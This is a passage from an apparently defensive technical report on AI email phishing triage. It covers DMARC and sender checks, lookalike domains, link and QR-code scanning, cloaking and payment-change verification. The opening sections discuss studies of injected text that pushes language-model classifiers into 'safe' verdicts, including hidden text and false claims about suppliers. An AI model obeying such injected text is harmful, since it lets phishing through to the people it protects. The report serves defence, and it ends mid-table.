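The way studies count unreadable answers can by itself produce a large gap between their reported success rates. Suppose 100 attacks lead to 5 "safe" verdicts, 20 unreadable answers and 75 phishing verdicts. The first study's method counts unreadable answers as successes, so the attack success rate is 25%. The second study's method excludes them, so the rate is 5 out of 80, or about 6%.

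The injected text probably matters at least as much. The first study's most effective messages included a reason to classify the page as harmless, whereas the second study's messages were direct requests for the label. The lower rates on email aren't due to newer models, since GPT-5 had higher rates in the main test than the older GPT-4o had in either email test.

The difference in input could also favour the attacker on web pages, which have many places for text that users don't see. Hidden text was generally more effective. Hasan and colleagues gave the models only plain text, so they couldn't test whether hiding the instructions in an email's HTML would make them more effective.

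Differences in the defender's prompt may be just as important. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models with 10 different system prompts on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing and none containing injected text. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt described a security-focused assistant, and 97% when it described an efficient one. This difference is larger than the gap between the other two studies.

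Litvak also found that more specific instructions can make a model worse at detecting phishing. Some models that did well with general safety advice had detection rates up to 19 percentage points lower when the prompt directed them to particular signals. Litvak suggests that specific instructions can replace a model's broader reasoning instead of adding to it. Something similar may have happened to Grok with the detailed prompt, although the two studies used different prompts and inputs.

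A published rate therefore applies to one combination of model, prompt, input and injected text. A defender who changes the prompt can't assume the rate stays the same, even with the same model.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models have replaced all seven models in the two injection studies. Searches of research papers in October 2026 found no test of whether injected text changes the email verdicts of models released in 2026. Vendors may have run such tests without publishing them.

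*AgentPhishing* (2026), a related benchmark, tests LLM email agents under adaptive attack, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. It uses language models to write synthetic workplace phishing emails. An agent's behaviour is different from a filter's verdict, because an agent might open a link in an email it was never asked to classify, or correctly recognise phishing and still reply to it.

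The old rates are not a reliable guide to current models, which may still be vulnerable. Better training could well make a model more resistant to blunt commands, but it would help less against a false statement about a supplier, because no model can check that from the email alone.

### What vendors see in real email

The experiments measure what happens when an attacker uses injected text, but the total harm also depends on how many attackers use it. Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 phishing emails and its filter normally catches 95% of them. If 100 of the emails contain injected text that reverses 40% of correct verdicts, the filter misses 38 emails on top of the usual 500. If all 10,000 contain it, the filter misses 3,800 more.

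There is no reliable figure for how common injected text is in email. Bertiger and Wescott put blunt commands at less than 1% but don't say of what. They probably mean less than 1% of the prompt injection that Sublime Security sees, since Scholten and Filar later wrote that padding and similar methods make up almost all of it. If so, the figure describes only the mix of attacks, not the share of emails that contain injected text.

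Wescott also told IT Brew he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases of padding in a single week. Without the number of emails Sublime examined that week, this can't be turned into a rate either.

His remark that Sublime had not seen the padding work is useful but weak evidence. Suppose he had seen a fair sample of 36 such attacks, and all of them had failed. If the true success rate were 8%, there would still be about a 5% chance of 36 failures in a row.

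But vendors' samples are selective, which can make the success rate look much lower than it is. Suppose attackers send 1,000 phishing emails with injected text, and the product catches 900. Recipients report 5 of the 100 that get through. The vendor then knows of 905 attacks, of which 5 succeeded, and would calculate a success rate of about 0.6%, when the true rate is 10%.

This bias can overstate or understate how common or effective an attack is. If blunt commands are easier to catch than false statements, the vendor's sample overrepresents them, and their true share is even lower. But the sample also misses any blunt commands that work so well that nobody notices the email. Sublime's data can't show which effect is larger.

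A defender can reduce the bias by searching all received mail for injected text, including messages the filter delivered as safe. The defender can then run each match through the filter with and without the injected text to see whether the text changed the verdict. A search for hidden text would still miss false statements in the visible body.

### Evidence from outside the vendors

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, analysed 2.9 million distinct phishing emails that people had reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, between June 2025 and June 2026. They write that phishing emails routinely contain invisible text to evade detection, but they removed it before the analysis because they wanted to study what recipients see. They don't report how many emails contained invisible text. Their one example,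 a button with invisible numbers between the letters of its label, splits words and contains no message for a model.

The collection would be a good place to count injected text, because it comes from many organisations instead of one vendor's product. However, it contains only emails that someone recognised as phishing and reported, so its figures don't describe all phishing, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They took the possibility of injected text seriously, and instructed GPT-5.1, which they used to classify the emails, not to follow any instructions in the content.

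Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) independently counted injections on web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Fewer than half of the matches were real injections, because the same phrases also appear in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

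Most of these pages were unrelated to phishing. Site operators added about 81% of the injections themselves, often to interfere with AI crawlers, and the most common template was a request for random numbers. The search also relied on typical phrases, so it would have missed a false claim about a billing provider or a block of newsletter text. The count is therefore a poor guide to injections on phishing pages, and even less useful for email.

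Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often models followed such instructions when summarising a page. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the rate was highest, at up to 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input kept more of the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. An email filter that converts HTML to plain text removes the same structure.

These rates are far below those reported by Koide and colleagues, who designed their messages to mislead a phishing detector. Nearly all of the instructions found on the web were direct commands to abandon the task. Koide and colleagues found no clear real-world cases of the attacks they tested, so their rates only show what a determined attacker could achieve.

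## Checking the sender and signs of impersonation

Software can check a sender without a language model, but an email identifies its sender in several places, and most checks cover only one of them.

### Four sender identities

| Identity | Purpose | What the recipient sees | In the Harbour Tools invoice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Envelope sender | The return address for undeliverable mail | Usually nothing | bounce@mail.harbourtools-billing.example |
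| Visible From address | The author's address | The address, although some mail programs hide it | accounts@harbourtools-billing.example |
| Display name | A readable name for the author | Usually the most prominent part | Harbour Tools Accounts |
| Reply-To | The address that receives replies | Often nothing until they reply | None |

The sending server gives the envelope sender to the receiving server before it transmits the message. The other three are in the message's headers. An attacker can write anything in any of the four, but email authentication limits forgery in only two, the envelope sender and the visible From address.

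The envelope sender and the From address often differ for innocent reasons. In the 2026 campaign that split words with tag characters, Microsoft found finance-themed domains in the From addresses, while most envelope senders matched the address format of ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform that the attacker was using. The platform's honest customers presumably have similar envelope addresses, so a rule that flags every mismatch would flag a lot of ordinary marketing mail.

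### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the envelope sender. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) describes how a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may use its name. The receiving server checks whether the server that connected to it is on the list. A pass means that the owner of the envelope domain authorised that server. SPF does not check the From address, so an attacker could pass with their own domain in the envelope and still put harbourtools.example in the From address, where the clerk will see it.

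With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending system signs parts of the message with a private key, and the receiving server checks the signature with a public key that the signing domain publishes. A pass proves that a system with the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. However, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) treats the signer as separate from the apparent author, so an attacker can put a valid signature from their own domain on an email that claims to come from Harbour Tools.

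DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) closes this gap by requiring a domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the From address. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, by Herr and Levine, sets out the current rules. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as RFC 9989 on May 19, 2026, and it replaces RFC 7489, which older guides cite.

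A receiving server applies DMARC as follows:

1. It takes the domain from the visible From address. If there is no domain or more than one, it normally can't complete the check.
2. It looks for a DMARC record at that domain and then at the domains above it. If it finds none, DMARC doesn't apply to the message.
3. It collects the domains that passed SPF or DKIM.
4. It compares each of them with the From domain. Under the relaxed rule, which is the default, they need only have the same organisational domain, usually the registrable domain. Under the strict rule, they must be identical.
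5. If at least one domain matches, the message passes. Otherwise it fails.
6. The receiving organisation decides what to do. The owner of the From domain can ask it to quarantine or reject messages that fail, but can't force it to.

These are the results for four combinations, assuming that each From domain has a DMARC record:

| Domain that passed SPF or DKIM | Visible From domain | DMARC result |
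| --- | --- | --- |
| harbourtools.example | harbourtools.example | Pass under either rule |
| mail.harbourtools.example | harbourtools.example | Pass under the relaxed rule only |
| pay-review.example | harbourtools.example | Fail |
| mail.harbourtools-billing.example | harbourtools-billing.example | Pass under the relaxed rule only |

RFC 9989 also changes how a server finds the organisational domain. Under RFC 7489, servers usually relied on a public list of endings, such as .co.uk, below which people can register names, but different servers could use different lists. Servers now make up to eight queries instead, moving up through the parts of the domain name. Software that still uses the old method may occasionally reach a different result.

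A message can also have no DMARC result, because its domain has no record or a query failed. Neither case is a pass, but a triage tool that accepted everything except "fail" would treat an email from a domain with no DMARC record as authenticated.

Messages with more than one From address need a separate rule, because an attacker can use the extra address to avoid the DMARC check while the recipient still sees the forged address. Herr and Levine write that most such messages are abusive or unwanted, so a filter can reasonably hold them without other evidence.

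### What a pass proves about the invoice

The invoice passes all three checks because the attacker can publish the necessary records for harbourtools-billing.example. The attacker can also ask receivers to reject mail that fails DMARC for this domain. Herr and Levine note that receivers have historically treated such strict policies as a more valuable signal, but if a filter lowered the risk score for a strict policy, the attacker could get the lower score by publishing a record, which takes a few minutes.

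Herr and Levine state that DMARC only addresses forged use of an exact domain. It doesn't cover lookalike domains or misleading display names. *Authentication-Results Header Field* (Kucherawy, 2019) gives the example of examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. A signed email from that domain gets a valid pass even though its owner clearly chose the name to mislead people. A pass also doesn't validate the part of the address before the @, so it isn't evidence that the sender of the invoice works in an accounts department.

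Authentication therefore proves that the sender controls a domain or has permission to use it, but not that the sender is honest or is who they claim to be. The other sender checks still depend on it. If an email has harbourtools.example in the From address but no DMARC pass, the match with the supplier's domain on file proves little, since anyone could have written that address. A pass makes the comparison reliable. The invoice email's pass confirms that it came from harbourtools-billing.example, which is not the supplier's domain.

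A pass doesn't always mean that the domain's owner permitted the message. Herr and Levine warn that many SPF lists cover very large ranges of servers, so a stranger who can send from one of those servers might pass without the owner's knowledge. Under the relaxed rule, an attacker who controlled a single subdomain of harbourtools.example could also pass as the main domain.

### Why genuine email can fail

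Suppose Harbour Tools sends an invoice to an address at a trade association, which forwards it to the clerk. The association's server isn't on the supplier's SPF list, so SPF will probably fail. DMARC needs only one matching result from SPF or DKIM, and DKIM signatures generally survive this kind of forwarding. The invoice therefore still passes DMARC if Harbour Tools signed it with its own domain. If the supplier relied on SPF alone, its genuine invoice fails DMARC.

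Mailing lists cause more trouble because they often add a footer or change the subject, which can invalidate the signature. According to Herr and Levine, mailing list software now replaces the author's From address with one on a matching domain so that the email passes DMARC. The recipient then sees a familiar name with an unfamiliar address. A check for impersonated colleagues will flag this unless it has an exception for the lists that staff use.

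Because of such cases, Herr and Levine say receivers must not reject an email solely because it fails DMARC and the domain's owner has asked them to reject failing emails. A receiver with no other information should treat the email as if the owner had asked for it to be quarantined. Herr and Levine also admit that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail, so some genuine messages will continue to disappear.

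### Where to read the result

Receiving servers commonly record these results in a header called Authentication-Results, which, as Kucherawy points out, often has no protection against forgery. It is trustworthy only if the receiving organisation handles it correctly:

1. When an email arrives from outside, the receiving server deletes every Authentication-Results header that claims to come from the organisation itself.
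2. The server carries out its own checks and adds a new header at the top, with an identifier for the organisation or the server.
3. Later software, including the AI email classifier, uses only headers with that identifier.

If incoming headers that use the company's identifier aren't deleted, the identifier is useless because an attacker can copy it. A defender can test this by sending a harmless email from an outside account, with a header that gives a false result under that identifier. If the false header is still there on arrival, the company's software can't safely rely on the real ones.

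This matters particularly when a system gives a language model the raw headers as text. A forged "pass" looks like any other line in the message, and the model can't verify which server wrote it. Ordinary software should read the trusted header instead and record the result and the domain it applies to. A filter should also ignore any spam confidence score that an email already has when it arrives from outside. Mascellino reports that Barracuda's October 2026 sample carried a trusted spam confidence score but doesn't specify which system assigned it.

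The same problem can occur with reported emails. If the clerk forwards the invoice to the security team as an attachment, the attached copy has its own Authentication-Results header. Kucherawy advises software to ignore results inside attached messages, because they may be old and the message has been outside the system that produced them. A triage tool should find the original delivery in the mail server's logs and use the result recorded there.

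### Comparing the domain with known suppliers

Once the server has authenticated the domain, software can check whether it exactly matches one in the company's supplier records. This is the most reliable test, and harbourtools-billing.example fails it. But most unfamiliar domains belong to honest senders, so a defender also needs to know which ones resemble a supplier's.

A common measure of resemblance is edit distance, the smallest number of characters someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one name into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. Here are the scores for three names compared with "harbourtools", which has 12 characters:

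| Name | Edits | Similarity | Contains "harbourtools" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| harbourtoo1s (digit 1 for the letter l) | 1 | 1 - 1/12 = 0.92 | No |
| harbourpools (an unrelated swimming pool company) | 1 | 1 - 1/12 = 0.92 | No |
| harbourtools-billing | 8 | 1 - 8/20 = 0.60 | Yes |

With a cutoff of 0.8, this check would flag the swimming pool company and miss the attacker's real domain. Searching the domain for the supplier's full name is just as easy and catches the attacker. This works well for a distinctive name such as Harbour Tools, but badly for a name like Summit, which appears in many unrelated domains.

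Character similarity helps with the other two names. If the software replaces look-alike characters with a single version before comparing, harbourtoo1s exactly matches the supplier's name, while harbourpools is still only close. The same method covers letters from other alphabets that resemble English ones. DMARC uses a plain ASCII encoding of domains with such letters, so the software has to convert each domain back to the characters that the recipient sees.

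False alarms increase with the number of suppliers. Suppose an unrelated domain has a 1 in 10,000 chance of resembling any particular supplier's domain. For a company that checks against 2,000 suppliers, the chance of at least one false match is then about 18% for each new unrelated domain. The real rate depends on how long and how unusual the suppliers' names are. A defender should measure it before the check affects delivery, by running the check on a few months of past mail and reviewing the matches.

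### Domain age and disposable domains

Some attackers don't imitate a particular company, so comparing their sender domains with those of known suppliers would find little. Microsoft counted 148 finance-themed sender domains in the tag-character campaign on February 9, 2026. The 20 busiest each sent roughly 19,000 to 30,000 of the flagged messages that day, and their names were combinations of just 28 ordinary words, such as "capital", "funding" and "boost".

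A domain's age may be more useful here. Microsoft describes the campaign's domains as disposable and says the attacker kept replacing them, although it doesn't report how old they were. Age can also contradict a claim about the sender. If registration records show that harbourtools-billing.example is nine days old, it can't have been sending the supplier's invoices for the past year.

Attackers can get around a minimum domain age by registering a domain and waiting, and legitimate new businesses also have new domains. Mail sent through a large webmail provider comes from an old domain even if the sender opened the account yesterday. The sending server's reputation has a similar problem when attackers use a marketing platform. About 92% of the campaign's daily volume came from a single block of IP addresses that belonged to the legitimate platform, so blocking those addresses would also have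 stopped honest customers' mail.

Microsoft reports that Defender for Office 365 flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on detection of the tag characters. The layers that flagged them included sender and domain reputation, authentication and brand impersonation detection, but also link reputation and machine-learning models that classify the message. Microsoft doesn't give a figure for each layer, so the sender checks alone may have caught far fewer.

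### Display names and Reply-To addresses

A sender can type anything as a display name, and Herr and Levine describe the misuse of display names as increasingly common. Software can check colleagues' names against the staff directory, and it should flag an email that has the finance director's name but comes from an address that isn't hers. It should first remove invisible characters and convert lookalike letters, or a small change to the name would defeat the comparison. It should also check whether the display name contains an email address, because an attacker could put accounts@harbourtools.example there, and on a phone the clerk might see only that.

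Checking outside senders' names against the staff directory can raise false alarms, because many people share a name and staff sometimes write from personal accounts. If a company receives 10,000 outside emails a day and 0.5% come from someone with the same name as an employee, a check against the whole directory would raise 50 alerts a day. Checking only the names of the 20 people who can approve payments would raise far fewer and still cover the names an invoice fraudster would most want to use. Those people can also register their personal addresses as exceptions.

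When a display name contains a supplier's name, the sender's domain needs a similar comparison with the supplier's recorded domain. "Harbour Tools Accounts" contains the name of a supplier whose recorded domain is harbourtools.example, but the email comes from another domain. This test would catch the invoice even if the attacker's domain looked nothing like the supplier's.

A separate Reply-To address is most useful to an attacker who can't receive mail at the From address, for example because they forged it. DMARC doesn't check Reply-To, so an email can pass even if the clerk's reply will go to a different domain. The Harbour Tools attacker owns the From mailbox and doesn't need a separate Reply-To, so the lack of a mismatch is not reassuring.

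Newsletters, ticket systems and mailing lists often legitimately use a Reply-To address that differs from the From address. A mismatch is more suspicious if the Reply-To address is on a lookalike domain or an ordinary webmail service, or if the supplier has never used it before. These checks only compare addresses, so they don't require a model to decide what the email is about.

The matching "From" and "To" fields in Barracuda's sample are also unusual in email from outside. When people email themselves, the message normally starts inside the company's own system. A message with matching fields deserves a closer look if it arrives from an outside server or reaches someone who isn't in the "To" field. Blind copies also leave the recipient out of that field, so a missing recipient is only a weak signal on its own.

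### Previous correspondence

A search of the mail logs for earlier contact should use the authenticated address and domain. A search for the display name "Harbour Tools" would also return the real supplier's past emails, which would make an attacker using that name look like a known contact.

Messages that staff sent to the address are better evidence than messages received from it, because an attacker can inflate the received count by sending a few harmless emails in the weeks before the invoice. Even so, an attacker who asks an innocent question may well get a reply. A long exchange that includes invoices the company has checked and paid is much harder to fake.

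A first message from an unfamiliar sender is weak evidence of fraud because every genuine relationship begins with one. It is stronger evidence when the sender claims to be someone the recipient already knows. The Harbour Tools invoice uses a known supplier's name, comes from a domain with no history and arrives while the company is still corresponding with the supplier at its real domain. Software can establish all three facts from the headers, the supplier record and the logs.

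### Where the sender checks mislead

| Situation | Authentication | Domain on file | Previous correspondence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An attacker uses a real account at Harbour Tools | Pass | Exact match | Long history |
| Harbour Tools really does use an outside billing company | Pass for the billing company's domain | No match | None at first |
| Someone forwards a genuine invoice | Sometimes fails | Match, unless the forwarder changed the address | Long history |
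| A new supplier sends its first invoice | Pass | Nothing to compare | None |

A compromised account is the most dangerous case because every sender check passes. An attacker who controls a supplier's account can reply within a genuine conversation and use the supplier's usual signature. A changed Reply-To address or an unfamiliar link destination or file type might reveal the fraud. For an invoice, the best automatic test is probably to compare its bank account number with the one on file. This can be done with a text search, so neither a language model's reading nor the supplier's good history affects the result.

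The outside billing company poses the opposite problem because its genuine invoice looks like the attacker's. Herr and Levine write that there is no generally accepted way for a domain's owner to publish a list of outside domains that may sign or send on its behalf. Harbour Tools therefore can't use its DMARC record to declare that harbourtools-billing.example works for it, and a defender can't look up whether it does.

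The supplier can solve this by letting the billing company send from an address such as invoices@billing.harbourtools.example and setting up SPF or DKIM to match. The invoice then passes authentication for the supplier's own registrable domain. If the supplier won't do that, the company receiving the invoices can confirm the billing company's domain once and add it to the supplier's record. It should add only that exact domain, not every domain containing "harbourtools", because an attacker could register one of those.

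### Confirming a change of payment details

None of these checks can prove that a request to pay into a new bank account is genuine. The company needs confirmation from the supplier through a contact it already had:

1. The clerk doesn't reply to the email or use a phone number, link or address from it. If the attacker controls the supplier's mailbox, even a reply to the correct address will reach them.
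2. The clerk finds a phone number in the contract or supplier record, and checks that nobody has changed it recently.
3. The clerk calls and asks the supplier whether its bank details have changed and what they are now. A contact who reads out the new account number provides better evidence than one who agrees with a number the clerk has just read out.
4. A second person compares the supplier's answer with the request and approves the change.

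Calling the supplier at the number on file doesn't depend on the supplier's email account. An incoming call is not a substitute, because the attacker can make one. Calling the number on file could still fail if the attacker had also taken over the phone line or had help from inside the supplier.

Changes to contact details need the same confirmation. Otherwise an attacker could send a new phone number in March and new bank details in April, and a clerk who followed the procedure correctly would call the attacker. The clerk should confirm a new number by calling the old one. If the old number no longer works, someone who has dealt with the supplier in person may be able to help confirm the change.

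A new supplier has no earlier contact on file, but the person who placed the order should know whom they dealt with. The company can also get a phone number from a signed contract or an official business register. A number on the supplier's website is weaker evidence if the clerk found the website through the email.

The attempt to change the account in the payment system should trigger the call, regardless of how the AI classified the email. If the company calls only about emails the AI flags as suspicious, injected text that produces a safe verdict also prevents the call. Checking every change is usually manageable. A company that receives 40 such requests a year and spends 15 minutes on each would need 10 hours.

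## Checking links and attachments

A phone call can stop a payment to the wrong account, but it can't protect a clerk who types a password into a fake login page or opens a harmful file. Software can check where a link leads and what an attachment contains without relying on a language model's reading of the email. The hard part is making sure the software examines the same page and file that the clerk would open.

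### Finding every address in the message

The software should extract addresses from the raw message, because the rendered message shows only some of them. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (Veit, Mossano and colleagues, 2026) describes many ways to disguise a link but doesn't measure how well they work. The table covers the places where a search for ordinary links could miss an address.

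| Where the address is | What the software has to do |
| --- | --- |
| A button that submits a form | Read the address to which the form sends its data |
| A link that contains only part of an address | Complete it as a browser would, using the base address set elsewhere in the HTML |
| Two links, one of them hidden by styling | Extract both, because styling loaded from the attacker's server can later change which one appears |
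| A QR code | Convert the image into an address |
| An attached document, email or calendar invitation | Open the file and repeat the extraction |

Ordinary code should extract the link addresses and decide which to open. If a triage agent makes that decision after reading the email, injected text could describe the link to pay-review.example as an unsubscribe link, and the agent might skip the only one that needs checking.

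### Comparing the displayed and actual domains

If a link's visible text looks like an address, software can compare it with the actual destination. The Harbour Tools link fails this test because its text shows harbourtools.example but it opens pay-review.example. Some mail programs warn the user about a mismatch, but Veit and colleagues found that a lookalike letter in the visible text can prevent the warning, because the program no longer recognises the text as an address. Converting lookalike letters first, as in the sender checks, avoids this. When the visible text is only "View invoice", the software can compare the destination with the supplier's recorded domain instead.

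Both comparisons depend on finding the registrable domain correctly. Software usually does this with the Public Suffix List, a list of endings such as .co.uk that older DMARC software also uses. It finds the longest ending on the list that matches the address and adds the part immediately before it. For www.bbc.co.uk, the ending is co.uk and the registrable domain is bbc.co.uk. A program that kept only the last two parts would get co.uk and treat every company with a .co.uk address as the same organisation.

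The list also includes some hosting services, such as github.io, that give each customer a subdomain. A phishing page on one customer's site therefore has a different registrable domain from every other customer's site. New services join the list regularly, so the software needs a current copy.

| Address | Registrable domain |
| --- | --- |
| billing.harbourtools.example/4471 | harbourtools.example |
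| harbourtools.example.pay-review.example/4471 | pay-review.example |
| pay-review.example/harbourtools.example | pay-review.example |
| A numeric server address | None |
| A link that contains the whole page as data | None |

Veit and colleagues point out that a link that contains the page itself has no domain to look up or block. The software should record "no domain" as a warning instead of leaving the field empty, because a later step could treat an empty field as meaning there is no problem.

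Code is better suited to this comparison than a language model, because a program that compares two strings would give the same answer whatever words the attacker added to the address. InjectDefuser, a defence built by Koide and colleagues, gives the model the registrable domain as a separate item and adds several other protections. With this defence, attacks that placed injected text only in the web address succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 and Gemma, but 7% against Llama and 8% against Grok. Grok's rate was lower, at 2%, with the ordinary detailed prompt.

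### Following a link to its final page

The destination in the email may be only the first of several addresses. The software should follow the link as follows:

1. Follow every redirect and record each domain on the way. A server can redirect a visitor before the page loads, and a script can do it afterwards, so a program that reads only the server's responses may stop too early. A limit on the number of redirects prevents endless loops.
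2. Look up the reputation of each domain. A match with a list of known phishing sites is strong evidence. The lack of a match says little about a new domain.
3. Open the final page in an isolated browser, which runs on a separate machine without access to the company's files or accounts. The software records the final address, a picture of the page, any downloads, and the address to which each form sends its data.
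4. Repeat the check when the clerk clicks the link, because the page may have changed.

Reputation lists work better for domains than for full addresses. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits, ready-made packages for building phishing sites, and found that 140 of them copied the site to a random new location on the server and redirected the visitor there. A list of full addresses would keep missing the new copies, but blocking the whole domain would stop them all. If the attacker uses a shared domain, however, that would also block the legitimate sites on it.

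Opening a link can also have side effects. Some links confirm a subscription or cancel an order as soon as anyone opens them. Others, like the one in the document-sharing email that Scholten and Filar analysed, contain the recipient's email address, so the attacker may learn from the scanner's visit that the mailbox is active. Removing the address before opening the link could avoid this, but the phishing page might then not load.

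Here are the results for the Harbour Tools link, if the attacker has done nothing to hide the page from scanners:

| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Extraction | One link, to secure.pay-review.example/4471 |
| Displayed and actual domains | harbourtools.example and pay-review.example, which don't match |
| Supplier record | No entry for pay-review.example |
| Redirects | One, to a login page on the same domain |
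| Reputation | Unknown, because the domain is new |
| Isolated browser | A Harbour Tools logo and a form that sends a password to pay-review.example |
| Check at the click | The same page |

The mismatch and the new domain could both have innocent explanations, but the form asks the clerk for a password on a domain that Harbour Tools has never used with this company. That is a good reason to block the link until someone has called the supplier.

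### Trusted services that redirect

Veit and colleagues distinguish between redirects that a website offers on purpose, for example to count clicks, and redirects caused by a mistake on the site. Both let an attacker begin a link with a trusted domain. A defender can't block every link to Google or Microsoft, so the filter has to evaluate the link by its final destination.

Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a campaign that reached more than 107,000 users on June 14 and 15, 2026. The email had another email attached, which looked like a Teams recording. The attached email displayed a voicemail notice with a button that led to Microsoft's real sign-in service. The attacker had registered an application with that service and asked the service to sign the visitor in silently. When that failed, the service sent the browser to the application's return address, a file host owned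 by the software company ClickUp. The recipient received a Windows batch file, which downloaded and ran a hidden installer.

According to Microsoft, both recipients and link scanners saw an address at Microsoft's sign-in service, which would mislead a scanner that checked only the first domain. A scanner that followed the link in an isolated browser would probably have received the batch file, because its browser would also have had no active session. It would still have found only well-known domains, so the useful evidence was that a voicemail button downloaded a Windows script.

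Extraction also has to continue inside attachments. In this campaign, the body of the outer email contained no button, only a line telling the reader to download the attached file.

### Pages that treat scanners differently

Cloaking means showing a harmless page to scanners and a phishing page to other visitors. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of methods for detecting malicious links, divides it into two kinds. In server-side cloaking, the server selects a page based on the visitor's network address or host name. In client-side cloaking, the page tests whether the visitor is human, for example with a pop-up or a CAPTCHA.

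Ousat and colleagues counted these methods in the source code of their 1,300 kits. A kit can use several, so the rows overlap.

| Method | Kits |
| --- | --- |
| Blocks particular network addresses | 600 (46%) |
| Checks the browser or program that the visitor uses | 439 (34%) |
| Looks up the visitor's internet provider | 312 (24%) |
| No evasion of any kind | 284 (22%) |

A blocked visitor typically gets a "page not found" message or a redirect to an innocent site such as Google. One kit blocked any visitor whose provider had "University" in its name, and another admitted only visitors from South Africa. Almost a third of the kits blocked addresses belonging to Google, and about a quarter blocked Microsoft's. A link scanner running in a large cloud service may therefore receive an error page where the clerk would get a login form.

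These kits date from 2020 to 2023, and Ousat and colleagues warn that more sophisticated kits may not have been collected. *PhishParrot* (2025) cites an earlier test of 23 security crawlers, which found that they had so little browser variety and so few network addresses that attackers could learn to recognise them.

*PhishParrot* uses a language model to choose a browser profile that the phishing page is likely to accept. An email filter can more simply base the profile on the recipient, without a model reading the attacker's text first. If the recipient works in Ireland on a Windows computer, the filter can visit the link from an Irish address with a Windows browser. It can also make a second visit from its usual address. A login form on one visit and an error page on the other suggest cloaking, although legitimate sites also vary by country and device.

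Cloaking makes a harmless scan result weaker evidence that a link is safe. Suppose a company receives 1,000 links to unfamiliar domains, and 50 of them lead to phishing pages. If 30 of those pages are hidden from the scanner, it finds only the other 20. Of the 980 links with a harmless result, 30 are still phishing, so a harmless result lowers the risk only from 5% to about 3%.

A scanner that stops at a CAPTCHA has not seen the page behind it, so the software should record the destination as unknown. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a campaign that took tens of thousands of users through several CAPTCHA and intermediate pages, partly to keep out automated defences. Microsoft counted 2.2 million phishing attacks behind a CAPTCHA in June 2026, down from nearly 12 million in March. Legitimate sites use CAPTCHAs too, so the presence of one doesn't prove phishing.

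The same campaign ended at a legitimate sign-in page. This is possible with an adversary-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker's server passes the real page to the victim and intercepts the login. The page would look the same as the genuine one, so the domain in the address bar is better evidence than the logo or layout.

### Destinations that change after delivery

An attacker can link to a harmless page while the email passes through the filter, then replace it with a malicious one an hour later. The check at delivery was correct at the time, but it no longer describes what the recipient will see when they open the link.

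Many email security products deal with this by replacing each link with an address of their own. When the clerk clicks, the product checks the original destination again before it lets the browser continue. This method has some drawbacks:

- The clerk who hovers over the link sees the security company's domain instead of pay-review.example, so the mail program should display the original destination separately.
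- The change to the body can invalidate the DKIM signature, which causes trouble if the clerk forwards the email outside the company.
- The product can't replace an address in a QR code, and may not replace links inside attachments.
- A cloaked page can hide from the scanner at the click just as it did at delivery.

Some companies open unfamiliar pages in an isolated browser and send only an image of the page to the employee's screen. This keeps harmful code off the employee's computer regardless of the scanner's verdict. The employee can still type a password into the page unless the isolated browser also blocks typing on unfamiliar domains.

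Microsoft recommends turning on automatic removal of emails that later prove malicious. It also warns that a calendar invitation can add a malicious link to a user's calendar without the user opening anything. Defenders should check that removing an email also removes its calendar entry.

### QR codes

A QR code is a link stored as an image. The FBI's *North Korean Kimsuky Actors Leverage Malicious QR Codes in Spearphishing Campaigns* (2026) warns that attackers use QR codes to get around URL inspection, rewriting and sandboxing. The victim scans the code with a phone, which is often outside the company's network and not covered by its security software.

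The software should convert every page of an attached document into a picture, look for QR codes in it, and send each address through the same steps as any other link. Of the QR code attacks that Microsoft detected in June 2026, 58% used PDF attachments and 40% used Word documents. Codes in the email body had almost disappeared, down from 5% three months earlier, so scanning only the pictures there would find very few of these attacks. Converting pages into pictures also helps detect codes that the attacker has assembled from several smaller images.

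A scanner that visits the link has to imitate a phone. According to the FBI, the redirecting servers collected the visitor's operating system, network address, language and screen size, and selected a login page designed for mobile devices. A scanner using a desktop browser might never have received that page.

Checking the first page a link opens may not be enough either, as one of the FBI's cases shows. In June 2025, the North Korean group Kimsuky invited staff of a strategic advisory firm to a conference that didn't exist. The QR code in the invitation opened a registration page, and a button on that page led to a fake Google login. A scanner that stopped at the first page would have recorded an event registration page with no password field.

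Microsoft detected 8.3 million QR code attacks in June, down from 18.7 million in March. These figures don't measure how well its scanner reads QR codes, because they leave out the attacks it missed.

The FBI recommends phone management or security software that can analyse the address in a QR code before the phone opens it. It also advises staff to contact the sender another way before they enter a password or download a file. For an invoice from Harbour Tools, staff would call the phone number already on file. A company could also decide that no invoice should require a QR code scan, but the rule would need exceptions for countries where ordinary invoices carry payment codes.

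### What type of file it is

An attachment has a name and a declared type, which is a label in the raw message that the mail program uses to decide how to treat the file. The sender chooses both, so software should compare them with the file's actual contents. For example, a PDF normally begins with a short fixed marker, and an HTML file contains recognisable page code.

Suppose the attacker has declared the Harbour Tools attachment to be a PDF:

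| Source | Type | Who decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File name | HTML, with a misleading ".pdf" before the real ending | The attacker |
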